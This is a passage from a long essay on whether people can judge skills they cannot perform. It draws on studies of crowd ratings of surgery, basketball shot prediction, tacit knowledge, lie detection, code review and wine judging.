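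A crowd's average rating can be steadier than the expert ratings it is meant to match. Powers, Boonjindasup and colleagues, in *Crowdsourcing assessment of surgeon dissection of renal artery and vein* (2016), compared crowd and expert ratings of 14 films of surgeons exposing the blood vessels of the kidney. The experts agreed poorly with one another (0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), yet the crowd's averages had a correlation of 0.82 with the experts' averages. Individual experts make errors too, and with only about three experts rating each film, fewer of those errors cancel out.

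### Harder operations

Most studies published up to 2021 reported at least moderate agreement between crowds and experts on surgical skill. *Measuring to Improve* (Ghani and colleagues, 2016) found this agreement in real prostate operations, where the crowd and fellow surgeons ranked the same surgeons lowest. Crowds have done much worse at judging some other difficult procedures.

In *Crowd-sourced and expert video assessment in minimally invasive esophagectomy*, Ketel, Klarenbeek and colleagues (2023) studied one of the hardest operations, the removal of the oesophagus through small incisions. They cut videos of eight operations into 64 clips of up to ten minutes. Two experts and more than 30 crowd workers scored each clip on a scale from 4 to 20. Both groups' scores averaged 14.34, but the crowd gave almost every clip about the same mark. Its scores for single clips ranged only from 12.84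 to 15.63, while the experts' ranged from 7.5 to 19.5. Agreement between the two groups on individual clips was 0.18, below the 0.7 that Ketel and colleagues would have accepted.

When judges can't see the difference they are looking for, some guess high and some guess low, so their average falls in the middle of the scale. An administrator who saw only the two overall averages would conclude that the crowd was as good as the experts.

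After watching the full films, the experts also filled in a longer form designed for this operation. Totals on that form had a correlation of 0.76 with the experts' clip scores and 0.19 with the crowd's. The comparison somewhat favours the experts, because the same two experts filled in both forms for each operation. The crowd was also poorly trained, since the only examples of good and bad surgery it saw were practice exercises. The sample of eight operations is also very small.

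Patients judged surgeons no better than paid strangers did. In *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy*, Olsen, Konge and colleagues (2023) recruited 149 volunteers, with a median age of 65, from a Danish patients' association and showed them films of surgeons removing a prostate on a simulator. Five of the surgeons were novices who had never performed robotic surgery on a patient, five had experience of other robotic operations, and five were experienced in this one. After each film, the volunteers said whether they would trust the surgeon to operate on them. They said yes to the novices 49% of the time and to each of the other two groups 52% of the time.

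The volunteers' scores separated novices from experienced surgeons on only one of the three parts of the operation. Two expert surgeons could tell those groups apart, but could not reliably tell either from the middle group. The volunteers faced a harder test, because Olsen and colleagues compared the volunteers' scores one part at a time but added up the experts' scores over all three. This difference doesn't explain the answers about trust. The 25 volunteers with a background in healthcare, mostly care workers and nurses, agreed slightly less with the experts than the other volunteers did.

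Two differences probably explain why the early studies went so much better. First, their surgeons varied more in skill, as Holst and colleagues acknowledged when they warned that laypeople might miss smaller differences. The surgeons in the oesophagus films were all consultants, and a narrow range of skill lowers the correlation even for a good judge. Second, the early studies used simpler tasks. Anyone can see a surgeon drop a needle or fumble a knot, but seeing that a smooth, confident cut is in the wrong place requires knowledge of anatomy.

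Difficulty may not be the only factor. Crowdsourced ratings of 30 videos did not correlate with trainees' experience, though the videos showed a common procedure in which trainees break up kidney stones with a laser (*Crowdsourced assessment of ureteroscopy with laser lithotripsy video feed does not correlate with trainee experience*).

### Do the ratings track what happens to patients?

Agreement with experts matters only if the experts are right, and in surgery their judgments can be checked against patient outcomes. In the best-known study supporting the experts, 20 American surgeons each submitted one film of a stomach bypass, and at least ten fellow surgeons scored each film. *Supporting laparoscopic general surgery training with digital technology* reports that higher-scoring surgeons had fewer complications and deaths among their patients. A later study of a different weight-loss operation,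 *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy*, found no link between fellow surgeons' ratings and overall complications, although higher-rated surgeons had lower rates of some specific complications.

Crowd ratings have a similar record. According to UroToday's *Technical Skill Assessment of Surgeons Performing Robot-Assisted Radical Prostatectomy* (2017), Ghani's group had 285 crowd workers score films of 29 Michigan surgeons joining the bladder to the urethra, then compared patients of the eight highest-rated surgeons with those of the seven lowest-rated. The high-rated surgeons' patients were less likely to return to hospital or have a catheter replaced, but just as likely to lose too much blood. Fifteen surgeons is a small sample, but the crowd workers had apparently seen something in a short film that the heart patients' online reviews did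 not reflect.

People have done poorly at predicting how a particular operation will turn out. *Feasibility of expert and crowd-sourced review of intraoperative video for quality improvement* (Goldenberg, Nabhani and colleagues, 2017) studied patients whose surgeons had removed the bladder and joined both ureters, the tubes from the kidneys, to a piece of bowel. In each patient, one join had later narrowed and the other had not. After watching 18 films, neither five busy surgeons nor 2,142 crowd workers could tell which joins would narrow. *Bariatric Surgeons Are Unable to Predict Complications Based on Surgical Video* (DuCoin, 2025) summarises a similar test with 25 stomach operations, 13 of which led to complications. Specialist surgeons predicted whether there would be a complication with 47.3% accuracy, about the same as chance. They expected more complications where the surgeon's technique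 had scored low, but technique scores did not predict complications in these 25 cases.

These failures don't contradict the favourable results. A surgeon's complication rate is averaged over hundreds of patients, so it can reflect a small difference in technique. One patient's outcome also depends on his health, anatomy and luck, little of which is visible on film. A layman who can't foresee a complication is therefore no worse off than the specialists, so we can learn little from this part of the evidence about what he loses by being unable to operate.

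### Must a judge be able to play?

The free-throw films are a more direct test of that question, because every shot had a definite result and the shorter clips did not show it. Over all ten clip lengths combined, the players judged far more shots correctly than anyone else.

| Viewers | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Share right when they gave a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 players | 66.67% | 3.83% | 29.50% | 95% |
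| 10 coaches and journalists | 43.83% | 16.92% | 39.25% | 72% |
| 10 students | 40.42% | 10.17% | 49.41% | 80% |

The players beat the students at the seven shortest clip lengths, from 426 to 852 milliseconds. They beat the coaches and journalists at every length except 497, 568 and 1,623 milliseconds. The ball left the shooter's hand at 781 milliseconds, so several of these clips showed none of its flight, and the players must have been judging from the shooter's body.

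The coaches and journalists watched about eight hours of basketball a week, roughly as much as the players, but they were no more accurate than the students at any clip length. They were more confident than the students, who mostly waited until they could see the ball in the air. The coaches and journalists answered sooner and were wrong more often, though the difference in errors fell just short of statistical significance.

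To look for a mechanism, Aglioti and colleagues also applied magnetic pulses to the part of the viewers' brains that controls movement and measured how strongly their muscles twitched, which indicates how ready a muscle is to act. In clips that stopped as the ball left the shooter's hand, a muscle that moves the little finger twitched more for misses than for hits, but only in the players. At that moment, the angle of the shooter's little finger was the only measured difference between a hit and a miss. The players seemed to be using their own control of the hand to interpret the shooter's hand movements.

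Aglioti and colleagues conclude that watching without doing is not enough for excellence. A weakness of the comparison is that the five coaches were former players, who had stopped about nine years earlier on average. If having once had the skill were enough, they should have raised their group's score. Either the ability fades without practice, or professionals in their twenties had some other advantage over men about nine years older. People who are unusually good at judging movement by eye may also be more likely to become professionals. Some evidence does suggest that practising a movement helps people recognise it. Aglioti and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who learned an unfamiliar movement became better at distinguishing it by eye, even when they could not see themselves practise.

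The study tested only predictions made from less than a second of someone else's movement. Coaches don't usually have to make such predictions. They decide who should play and what a player should practise, and they have a season of results to go on. The players' advantage in the study doesn't show that they would make those decisions better than coaches do.

### A sociologist among physicists

Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff, argue that people can acquire much of an expert's understanding without the expert's practical skill. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007) they distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about that work as its practitioners do. A person acquires interactional expertise through long conversation with practitioners, and cannot get it from textbooks alone.

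Collins had been studying the physicists who search for gravitational waves since the 1970s, without doing any of their physics. To test himself, he and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered seven questions written by another physicist in the field. Nine researchers in the field then read both sets of answers, knowing that only one came from a physicist. Seven could not tell which one, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

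Collins, Evans and their colleagues ran similar games with other groups. Colour-blind people answered questions as if they could see colours, and judges mostly failed to pick them out. People without perfect pitch who pretended to have it were easier to catch. Collins and Evans say this is because colour-blind people grow up surrounded by talk about colour, while few people grow up among people who have perfect pitch.

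The physics test involved only one man, Collins, and seven questions, and it measured how well he could talk about physics. He did not have to find the mistake in a faulty analysis or pick the better of two detector designs, so the test doesn't show how well he would judge such things. Someone who can follow an expert argument has a better chance than Goldman's layman of noticing when an answer is evasive or a dissenter is being ignored. But Collins needed decades to learn to follow such arguments. A little exposure may also help. In the study by Paley and colleagues, students who had edited the cataract films gave scores closer to the experts' than the crowd did.

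Collins and Evans do not think any of this lets people judge those who know more than they do. In their view, experts judge reliably only downwards, when they assess people with less expertise in the same field. People who judge upwards may feel just as sure, but they have much less reason to be.

### Kruger, Dunning and their critics

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning made the strongest case that judging a task depends on being able to do it. They argued that the skills needed to do something well are often the same ones needed to judge whether it has been done well. If so, poor performers would make mistakes and be unable to see them. They gave students at Cornell tests of humour, logic and grammar and asked them to guess how they ranked. Students in the bottom quarter ranked at about the 12th percentile on average but guessed they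 were at about the 62nd.

Critics replied that a graph like this can appear even if poor performers judge themselves as well as anyone else does. Suppose everyone guesses that they are at the 65th percentile. The bottom quarter, whose true average is 12.5, will overrate themselves by an average of 52.5 points, and the top quarter, whose true average is 87.5, will underrate themselves by an average of 22.5. The best students look more perceptive only because 65 is closer to 87.5 than to 12.5.

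Luck adds to the effect. A test score reflects both skill and chance, so the bottom quarter includes some people who had a bad day. Their guesses about themselves, based on how they usually do, will look too high. Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller made this criticism in 2002, combining it with the fact that people tend to think themselves above average. Kruger and Dunning answered that correcting for the unreliability of their tests reduced the pattern but did not remove it.

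Later studies disagree about how much of the effect remains. In 2020 Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski compared 929 people's estimates of their own intelligence with their test results, using methods that avoid the artefact. They found no sign that low scorers misjudged themselves more than others did. A year later Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths fitted statistical models to large online samples in grammar and logic, and concluded that low performers were somewhat worse at telling whether their own answers were right.

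Kruger and Dunning also ran a smaller test of how people judge others rather than themselves, which the criticism mostly doesn't address. They invited back the best and worst students from the grammar test and gave each of them five other students' papers to mark. The worst students marked less accurately, and they kept their high opinion of themselves even after seeing better papers. The best students had assumed that others did about as well as they did, and raised their opinion of themselves after seeing the papers.

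This result is unsurprising, because judging an answer in a grammar test takes the same knowledge as giving it. A student who believes that "between you and I" is correct will use it in his own paper and pass it in someone else's, and he sees no result, such as a missed shot, that would correct him. Kruger and Dunning accepted that other tasks differ, giving the example of a basketball coach who understands the game but could not dunk. That exception holds for tactics but, if Aglioti and colleagues are right, not for predicting a shot from the movement of the shooter's hand.

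### What an unskilled judge can still do

Lack of skill impairs judgement least when people can see the results and see enough of them. It also matters little when only a weak voice or a lack of time stops them from doing the work. It matters most when the result is hidden and they can find a mistake only by knowing what should have been there instead. In grammar, and probably in the finer points of an operation, people who cannot do the task usually cannot judge it.

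Crowds fall between these cases. Their rankings can hold up when the surgeons differ widely in skill and the task is simple, but their marks are too generous to decide who passes. Both findings fit a suggestion by Holst and colleagues that a crowd could quickly pick out the trainees who seem to be struggling, so that experts could spend their time on them. This works only if struggling trainees look clumsy, because a trainee who makes mistakes smoothly would get a good score from the crowd and no expert would watch the film.

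## People who do well what they judge badly

The term tacit knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples, from an earlier book, is cycling. A cyclist who starts to fall to the right turns the handlebars to the right, and riding in a curve pushes him upright. For a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the curve must be inversely proportional to the square of his speed. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it doesn't teach anyone to ride.

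People who cannot explain a task may still judge it very well. English speakers say "a big red ball" and hear at once that "a red big ball" is wrong, but few can state the rule that puts size before colour. People may also judge their own work better or worse than other people's. A liar knows that his own story is false but often can't tell when somebody else is lying. Someone rereading his own letter tends to see what he meant to write, so he misses a typing error that he would notice in a friend's. People can therefore fail separately at explaining a skill, judging their own performance and judging other people's, and most studies of skilled people's blind spots show only one of these failures.

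### Explaining a skill

Surgeons leave out a great deal when they teach. Maura Sullivan and her colleagues at the University of Southern California filmed three experts teaching an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. They compared the lessons with a full list of steps compiled from interviews with these surgeons and three others. On average, the experts left out 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions, and they described how to carry out only 13% of the actions. This shows that the experts failed to explain many steps, but the researchers did not test whether the experts would notice a trainee skipping one.

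The best-known experiments on this failure use a simulated sugar factory. On each turn the player hires between 100 and 1,200 workers and then sees how much sugar the factory has made, with a target of 9,000 tons. The player never sees the rule that sets the output:

output = 2 × workforce − previous output

The rule counts workers in hundreds and sugar in thousands of tons, and keeps output between 1,000 and 12,000 tons. On about two-thirds of turns, the computer also adds or subtracts 1,000 tons at random. Without this random change, 900 workers will make 12,000 tons if the last output was 6,000, but only 6,000 tons if the last output was 12,000. Players find this confusing because the same decision keeps having different results.

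Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, found that practice made people better at controlling such systems but no better at answering written questions about them. Explaining the system to people improved their answers, but it improved their control only when they also had to talk through what they were doing as they played. In some of the results, the better players gave worse answers.

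For many of the questions, players had to predict the factory's next output from its current output and a new workforce, which they could do without stating a rule. The failure in these experiments therefore lies somewhere between being unable to explain the system and being unable to judge what it will do.

### Were the questions good enough?

Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, argued that experiments like these had not shown that anyone learns unconsciously. They held that to show unconscious learning, researchers must ask about the knowledge people are actually using (the information criterion), and the test must be able to detect everything relevant that people consciously know (the sensitivity criterion).

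Don Dulany's 1961 experiment shows how a researcher can fail the first condition. In earlier studies, people had said whatever words came to mind while the experimenter murmured approval after every plural noun. They began to produce more plurals but could not say what had earned the approval. Dulany found that people given this task thought they were supposed to stay on the same subject. Someone who won approval for "emeralds" went on to "rubies", which was also a plural. Their conscious theory was wrong, but it explained why they produced more plurals.

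Shanks and St. John suspected that something similar happened in the sugar factory. A player may memorise moves that worked, such as hiring 800 workers after an output of 6,000 tons. He might be able to recite these moves but would do badly on questions about how the factory works in general. They suggested having each player instruct a partner and measuring how well the partner did. When other researchers tried this with people who had learned to recognise letter strings that followed hidden rules, the partners did worse than their instructors. The instructors had not passed on everything they knew, perhaps partly because they had to recall it without prompts.

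The dispute has lasted partly because one side has to prove that conscious knowledge is absent. Reber (2013) points out that researchers have defined this kind of memory by what it lacks, such as conscious awareness, and no one can be sure that a better question would not have brought the knowledge out. Better questions do help. In interviews after their lessons, Sullivan's surgeons described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% when probed.

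### What ball-catchers believe

Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, tried to meet both conditions with a skill that most people learn as children. When a ball comes straight at a fielder, he can tell where it will land relative to him from the angle of his gaze as he watches it. If the ball is going to hit him in the eye, his gaze keeps rising until the end, but more and more slowly. If it is going to land in front of him, his gaze eventually starts to fall. If it is going over his head, his gaze rises faster and faster. Films of fielders show that they run at a speed that keeps their gaze rising more and more slowly, which brings them to the ball.

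Reed and colleagues first asked 18 people who thought themselves good at ball games how they knew which way to move. Only one, a physics student working out an answer on the spot, mentioned the angle of gaze, and he got the details wrong. Some of the others credited experience. The rest said they watched for the highest point of the ball's flight, and ran forward if that point was nearer the thrower and back if it was nearer themselves. They can't be doing this, because fielders set off in the right direction before the ball reaches its highest point, and a person facing the ball cannot see when it does.

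In the second experiment, 24 students learned about the angle of gaze and then tried to imagine how it would change during five kinds of throw. Their answers scored 28% for accuracy for a ball caught at eye level and 98% for one of the other throws, but they were equally confident about all five. Most thought their gaze must go up and then down because the ball does.

In the third experiment, nine students caught balls while paying attention to their gaze, and after each catch they chose which of seven descriptions best matched how it had moved. On the catch closest to eye level, only one student chose correctly. Six said that their gaze had risen and then stayed level, and two said that it had dropped sharply at the end. The first mistake is small, since the gaze is rising slowly by then. The second is more serious, because a fielder who ran so that his gaze dropped would miss the ball.

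Nine people is a small sample, and the results give Shanks and St. John some support. Average accuracy for eye-level catches rose from 28% when people imagined the catch and described it in their own words to 53% when they chose from a list straight after a real catch. But so many catchers are confidently wrong that it is hard to argue they know the truth and are too unsure to say it. In the third experiment, the better players were more confident than the others but no more accurate.

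A coach who relied on such players' accounts would teach beginners to watch for the top of the ball's flight. It matters little to the coach whether the players' true knowledge is unconscious or merely hard to get at. The players were also mistaken only about how they catch, and every one of them knew whether he had caught the ball.

### Judging one's own performance

People find it harder to judge their own work when the result is less clear than a caught ball. In 2025 METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took them 19% longer with AI.

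The tools have improved so much since early 2025 that the slowdown finding is out of date, but the misjudgement is still informative. These programmers were good at their jobs and had just spent many hours doing the work they were assessing, but they had nothing to compare it with. A programmer does each task only once, either with AI or without it, so he never sees how long it would have taken the other way.

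Doctors also have trouble judging their own competence. In 2006 David Davis and colleagues reviewed 20 comparisons between doctors' ratings of themselves and outside measures of their competence. In 13 of them there was little or no relationship, or the doctors who rated themselves higher did worse. This suggests that years of practice are not enough to teach people how well they are doing. But some of these doctors were presumably not very good, so the review doesn't isolate people who do well without realizing it.

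### Judging other people: lies

Most people can tell a convincing lie, but very few can reliably spot one. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies in which 24,483 judges tried to tell, without training or equipment, whether people were lying. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

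This effect is larger than about 60% of those that social psychologists have measured in the same way, but it is of little use to anyone who has to decide about one person. If 50 of 1,000 statements are lies, such a judge will catch about 24 of the lies and disbelieve about 370 true statements, so about 94% of his accusations will be false.

Bond and DePaulo found that people whose work involves catching liars, such as police officers, were no more accurate than anyone else. In a typical study, students tell lies with little at stake, but *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) reports that accuracy varies little from one setting to another. It also reports that individuals barely differ in ability. An employer therefore can't solve the problem by selecting people who are good at detecting lies.

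Taking a majority vote would not help much either. A majority of 101 such judges would be right only about 79% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated, and in fact they share many of their mistakes. Hartwig and Bond found that people tend to think someone is lying if they seem incompetent or unsure, so most judges will disbelieve an honest person who stumbles over their words.

Hartwig and Bond also asked whether judges look for the wrong signs or have few signs to see. They compared the behaviour that makes people seem dishonest with the behaviour that actually accompanies lying, and the two matched fairly well. Judges go wrong mainly because liars give little away. Of the 158 possible signs of lying that researchers have examined, most had no connection with it, and most of the rest had only a weak one.

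Like the catchers, people who judge whether someone is lying are wrong about how they do it. Levine (2018) notes that people all over the world believe that liars avoid eye contact. But in Hartwig and Bond's data, eye contact was only weakly related to whom people took for a liar.

Lying, unlike singing or catching, succeeds only when it fools the judge. Lying is easy largely because lies are hard to spot, so lie detection is a poor guide to tasks where the performer isn't trying to fool anybody. In everyday life, people usually discover lies in other ways. When Hee Sun Park, Levine and colleagues asked students in 2002 about a lie they had discovered, most had learned of it from other people, physical evidence or a confession, often long afterwards.

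### Judging other people: teaching and code

Observers have difficulty telling how good teachers are, even though most teachers want them to see it. In *Do we know a successful teacher when we see one?*, Strong, Gargani and Hacifazlioglu (2011) showed judges films of teachers whose effect on pupils' test scores was already known. In three experiments, run under increasingly favourable conditions, the judges largely agreed with one another but were poor at identifying the effective teachers, even when they were experienced educators.

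In these experiments, agreement between judges showed only that they shared an idea of what good teaching looks like, though a head teacher who received matching reports from two classroom inspectors would probably trust them. The judges failed for a different reason from the lie-catchers, because the films did contain useful evidence. Strong and colleagues found that some items on an established observation form, which dealt with how the teacher taught, predicted pupils' progress. The judges missed this evidence when they formed their overall impressions.

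Test scores are an imperfect standard because they leave out much of what parents want from a school, and one teacher's results can vary a lot from year to year. The judges may have been responding to something valuable that the tests don't measure, such as whether the children were enjoying themselves. Even so, they could not do the task the researchers gave them, and schools often give observers the same task.

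Programmers who check one another's code face a similar problem, since a security flaw usually has no visible effect until someone exploits it. Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to examine a small web application with seven known flaws. None of them found all seven, and the more experienced developers did not necessarily do better. Developers who reported more real flaws also reported more false ones, so they probably differed partly in how readily they called something a flaw.

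Reviewers often miss flaws they would recognise. In a later experiment by Larissa Braz and colleagues, many developers overlooked a well-known type of flaw, then found it once somebody told them it was there. They knew what the flaw looked like but had not been looking for it. In practice nobody can give a reviewer that warning, because anyone who knew about the flaw would fix it.

Much of the code that people now review comes from AI systems. In 2026 METR asked maintainers of well-known software projects to review changes written by AI systems up to late 2025, all of which had passed the projects' automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. Tests are a way to judge code by its outcome, and the maintainers who read the code saw problems that the tests did not reveal.

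METR could estimate the maintainers' inconsistency because it had mixed in some changes by human programmers that the same projects had already accepted. The maintainers rejected about a third of these, so their standard is rather unsteady, even though there is no ground truth to show which decision was right in each case. The exercise measured what reviewers reject and how consistent they are. It provides little evidence about false acceptance because METR, unlike Edmundson and colleagues, did not plant flaws and count how many got through.

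As the table shows, none of these studies of lies, teaching and code was designed to compare how well the same people judged a task and how well they performed it.

| Study | Task | What people did badly | Did researchers measure how well the same people performed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan and colleagues | An emergency operation | Explaining | No, they relied on the surgeons' reputation |
| Berry and Broadbent | Running a simulated system | Explaining, or predicting | Yes |
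| Reed and colleagues | Catching a ball | Explaining | Yes, in the third experiment |
| METR, 2025 | Programming | Judging their own speed | Yes |
| Bond and DePaulo | Lying | Judging others | Usually not, since different people lied and judged |
| Strong and colleagues | Teaching | Judging others | No |
| Edmundson and colleagues | Secure programming | Judging others | No |

This hardly matters for lying, because the liars and the judges are the same kind of ordinary people. It matters more for teaching and code. A developer who overlooks a flaw in someone else's program may well put the same flaw in his own, in which case he can neither perform the task nor judge it. The woman with amusia who sings well but cannot hear wrong notes is better evidence that people can perform some tasks they cannot judge, though she is only one person.

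### Two reversals in the laboratory

In some experiments, the same people do better on the version of a problem that looks harder. People can usually recognise more than they can recall, but in 1973 the psychologists Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson reversed this. They had people study pairs of words such as "glue" and "chair", and told them to remember the second word of each pair. Later they gave people a more obvious prompt, such as "table", and asked for any words it brought to mind. People often wrote "chair". When they then had to mark which of these words came from the original list, they marked only about a quarter of those that did. But when they saw the first word of each pair again, they recalled about 63% of the second words.

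People failed to recognise words in their own handwriting that they could recall a few minutes later. They had learned "chair" as something related to glue, and next to "table" it didn't seem to be the same word. The comparison favours recall, because people had the helpful prompt only in that test. But it does show that people can misjudge something when they see it outside the setting in which they learned it, even if they have the knowledge they need.

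The second reversal concerns falling objects. In *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, Smith, Battaglia and Vul showed students a ball swinging from a cord on a screen. In one task, the computer cut the cord at a marked point, and students had to place a bucket where the ball would land. In another, the bucket stayed still, and students chose when to cut the cord. Finally, on paper diagrams showing the pendulum at four points in its swing, students drew the path the ball would take if someone cut the cord there.

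The ball stops for an instant at the end of its swing, so if the cord breaks there, the ball drops straight down. If the cord breaks at the lowest point, the ball is moving sideways and falls in a curve. The students' drawings were often wrong, and different students made different mistakes. But their choices with the bucket and the cord were what one would expect from people who understand how things fall and are slightly unsure of what they see.

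Smith and colleagues then checked whether the students drew badly because the diagrams did not move. Watching the pendulum swing told people more about the ball's speed, but their drawings did not follow more accurate physics. Smith and colleagues conclude that people use different knowledge for different tasks, and that the knowledge they use when they act is better. The students were not asked whether a path drawn by someone else was right, so their task was closer to explaining than to judging. Still, an examiner who had seen only the drawings would have badly underestimated what the students could do.

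### Why doing can be easier than judging

Doing can be easier than judging partly because the performer chooses which situations to get into. A taxi driver who knows one good route to the airport can get passengers there on time, but he may not know whether a colleague's route through the back streets is faster. For the same reason, it is easy to write a program that stops, even though no method can determine whether every program someone else might write will stop.

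Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, used this idea to explain the odd results from the sugar factory. With 12 possible outputs and 12 possible workforces, a player can meet 144 different situations. A player who reaches 9,000 tons and keeps hiring 900 workers will go on making about 9,000 tons, so he keeps seeing the same few situations. A bad player swings from 2,000 tons to 12,000 and sees many more. The questions at the end cover the whole range, so the bad player has already seen more of the situations in them.

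Buchner and colleagues tested this on 38 students, who played two rounds of 30 turns. In the second round, students who came across a greater number of different situations hit the target less often (a correlation of -0.40) and later answered more questions correctly (a correlation of 0.37). Students correctly answered 56% of the questions about situations they had come across during play and 39% of the questions about other situations.

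Over the whole group, good players were not significantly worse at the questions. Buchner and colleagues thought this was because a few students had learned almost nothing, and so did badly at both tasks, while a few had understood the whole system and did well at both. They used a statistical method to separate out ten such students, and among the other 28, better players gave clearly worse answers (-0.73). That figure is probably too high, because the method had sorted the students by those same two scores. But the method had not used the number of situations each student met, and students who met more situations tended to have worse control (-0.67) and give better answers (0.64).

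In a second experiment, contrary to the researchers' expectations, a wider range of experience did not by itself make students better at predicting what the system would do. Half of the students had to aim for a new target in each of three rounds, which forced them to see more of the system. They met about 40 different situations on average, compared with 31 for students who kept one target, but they answered fewer questions correctly, 8.2 out of 24 compared with 9.7. They remembered less about particular situations, perhaps because they had met each one too few times, and often relied on knowing what happened at the extremes, such as that hiring the fewest possible workers always gives the lowest output.

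A performer can also correct mistakes before they matter. The fielder speeds up or slows down whenever his gaze starts to move the wrong way, so he reaches the right place without having to work out where the ball will land. A spectator who has to say halfway through the flight where it will land can't adjust this way. A liar has both advantages, since he can choose a story he is comfortable with and change it if his listener looks doubtful, while the listener has to deal with whatever story he hears.

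Being corrected quickly also helps people learn. Psychologists consider regular conditions and quick, clear feedback necessary for reliable intuition, and a fielder gets both with every ball. Someone who judges a stranger honest or a piece of code safe may never find out whether they were right.

This doesn't explain every case. Students did well in the bucket task even though the computer hid the ball once it had left the cord, so they could not correct their aim by watching it fall. They also showed no sign of learning from being told whether they had hit the bucket. In lie detection, better feedback could help only to a limited extent, because liars show so few signs of lying.

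Where the explanation holds, it also limits what anyone can learn by watching experts. Demonstrations by the best sugar-factory players would include hundreds of turns at around 9,000 tons and hardly any at 2,000. A machine trained on them would learn how to stay on target, but not how to get back there after a serious mistake.

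## Taste in art and in research

Taste is judgment of quality where there is no agreed test, as with poems, wines and, to a surprising extent, research plans. A program, by contrast, either has a security flaw or doesn't, whether or not a reviewer can tell. Taste also differs from preference, because someone who says that one novel is better than another thinks that people who disagree have missed something, while someone who prefers strawberry jam to apricot makes no claim about anyone else. Judgments of taste are hard to check when they can only be compared with other people's.

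### Hume's good critic

The philosopher David Hume described two conflicting common opinions about taste in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). One is that a feeling of beauty can't be mistaken, because it isn't about anything beyond itself. The other is that some judgments about art are absurd. Hume thought that anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby equal to Milton was as wrong as someone who called a molehill as high as Tenerife.

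Hume's standard for good art was the joint approval of good critics. Such critics have sound sense, notice fine details, have long practice with the art, have compared many works and are free of prejudice.

Hume borrowed a story from *Don Quixote* to explain what he meant by noticing fine details. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a cask. One says it is good apart from a hint of leather, and the other says the same but for a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is empty and an old key on a leather strap turns up at the bottom. Hume remarks that the men's palates would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the cask, but this would have been harder to prove. People who judge a poem have no comparable way to prove they are right.

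Readers have often called this account circular, since good art is what good critics like, and good critics seem to be the people who like good art. The objection doesn't apply to most of Hume's five traits. One can find out whether a reviewer has read widely, or has a grudge against the author, without first deciding which poems are good. It is harder to check in this way whether the reviewer notices fine details. Hume also accepted that some disagreements involve no mistake, as when a man prefers Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty.

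Hume thought that time exposes passing fashions, and pointed out that readers had admired Homer for two thousand years. But long admiration may partly sustain itself, because people tend to like what they see often. The psychologist James Cutting repeatedly showed students little-known Impressionist paintings during a course, and they lost their usual preference for the famous ones. In 2013 the philosopher Aaron Meskin and his colleagues tried the same thing with Thomas Kinkade, a popular painter whom critics despise, and students liked his paintings less the more they saw them. Familiarity evidently doesn't help every picture, so something in the pictures must matter too.

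People who measure taste still work much as Hume suggested. *DesignTaste* (2026), a test of AI systems' visual design, cites the psychologist Teresa Amabile's method for measuring creativity, which relies on independent judgments by experts in the field. In April 2026 Anthropic called a new model "more tasteful", and a spokesperson explained to Axios that its work came closer to what an experienced practitioner would consider great (*AI's taste test*, 2026). This approach only works if experienced people judge reasonably consistently.

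### The same wine three times

Robert Hodgson, a winemaker and retired professor, tested how consistently expert judges scored wines at the California State Fair's wine competition between 2005 and 2008. Each panel of four judges received 30 wines. Without telling the judges, Hodgson included some wines three times, poured from the same bottle. Only about 10% of the judges kept their scores for the same wine within one class of medal. Another 10% sometimes gave a wine bronze on one tasting and gold on another. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked.

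Hodgson then compared the results of 13 American competitions. Of the 2,440 wines entered in more than three of them, 47% won at least one gold medal, but 84% of those winners received no award in at least one other competition. Winning gold at one competition hardly raised a wine's chance of winning gold at another.

The results show that an expert's score was a poor guide even to that expert's own next score. A judge this inconsistent can't reliably agree with anyone else either, however good his palate is on average. The results don't show that all wines taste alike, since the judges tried many wines in a row, which tires the palate, and producers presumably don't enter their worst bottles.

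Combining tasters' judgments makes them much more reliable. *TasteBench* (2026) reports on panels of 627 untrained people who rated foods. Their agreement was only 0.077, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given two products, the median taster preferred the one that the rest of the panel preferred 65% of the time. But the panel's average ranking had a reliability of 0.825 in a comparison of one half of the panel with the other. Hume's joint verdict can therefore be steady even when individual tasters disagree. For a company that wants to know what customers will enjoy, the average customer is the right judge. But Hume wanted the average of good critics, and adding more ordinary tasters to a panel doesn't make them good critics.

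### Silent pianists and strawberry jam

Hume's critic attends only to the work, but experiments published in 2013 by the psychologist and pianist Chia-Jung Tsay suggest that music juries may also be influenced by what they see. Tsay played people six-second clips of the top three finalists in international classical competitions and asked them to pick the winner. Professional musicians said that sound mattered most, yet they picked the winner about 47% of the time from silent video and only about a quarter of the time from sound alone. Guessing would give 33%, and they did no better than that with both sound and picture.

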